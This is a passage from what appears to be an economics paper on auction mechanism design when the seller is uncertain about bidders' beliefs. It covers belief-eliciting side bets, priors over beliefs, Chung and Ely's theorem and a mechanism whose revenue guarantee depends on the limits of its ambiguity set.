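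Asking bidders what they believe is more direct. A seller running a plain auction could offer each bidder an optional bet that pays 66 pennies if the rival turns out to be low and costs 34 pennies if not. A high bidder who thinks the chance of a low rival is above 0.34 accepts. Offering different odds to different bidders would let the seller estimate the belief precisely for very little money. Sellers rarely have this kind of data because they rarely collect it. The harder problem is that next month's bidders may know something that this month's did not, so their beliefs may differ.

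A seller can also put a prior on beliefs without any such data. Suppose her estimate of the probability that high bidders give to a low rival has a normally distributed error, the same for all of them. If the standard deviation is 0.01, she should run side bets that tolerate an error of about 0.03. High bidders then fall outside the tolerance about once in 740 sales, and she earns roughly 68.1 on average, against 66.67 from the reserve. If the standard deviation is 0.02, no size of bet beats the reserve. Even if bidders' beliefs match the frequencies in sales records, she would need to know which rivals about 2,200 high bidders had faced to get the standard deviation down to 0.01. On this view, planning for the worst case over beliefs is close to what a sensible expected-value seller would do, and it costs her about 2% of revenue in the rare market where she knows beliefs very well. Chung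 and Ely's theorem also supports this, because it shows that for regular distributions there is a prior over beliefs under which dominant strategies are optimal.

The objection that the ambiguity set is itself a guess is harder to answer. If the seller takes the three rows of the first table as her whole set, she can find a mechanism with a much better guarantee than any of the three auctions. In one such mechanism, a bidder who reports 10 receives 1 if the rival does not report 100 and pays 30 if the rival does. Bidders who report 100 buy at 100. If nobody reports 100, each bidder who reported 10 gets the object with probability 1/2, at a price of 10.

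When values are mostly low, low bidders expect to gain 0.16 from the bet and take part, and the seller earns 18.70. If her original model is right, or if high bidders are only slightly mistaken, low bidders expect to lose more than 9 and stay away. The mechanism then works like a reserve of 100 and earns 66.67. It earns at least as much as the reserve in every row, and its guarantee is higher than the plain auction's.

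The mechanism achieves this only because the set contains no larger errors. If high bidders put the chance of a low rival above 0.395, they report 10, and revenue per sale falls below 10 in a market where the reserve earns 66.67. The mechanism is fitted to the limits of the set, like the maxmin prices that Ball and Kattwinkel found to collapse just outside the ambiguity set. The seller can add the larger errors and solve again, but if she continues until she has admitted every belief, Chung and Ely's result leads her back to the reserve. Admitting every belief is also a choice, because it includes bidders who are certain of things that no evidence supports. A seller who leaves those bidders out has to decide which beliefs to admit.

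A seller can also have better evidence about bidders' beliefs than about their values, and a rule to average over values and distrust beliefs would then be wrong. A seller new to a market that her bidders know well has no reason to average over values, and she has better grounds for trusting the bidders' beliefs about one another than her own estimates. She would do well to guard against the worst case in values and let the bidders' knowledge set the price, as a first-price auction or the mechanism that prices from one past sale does.
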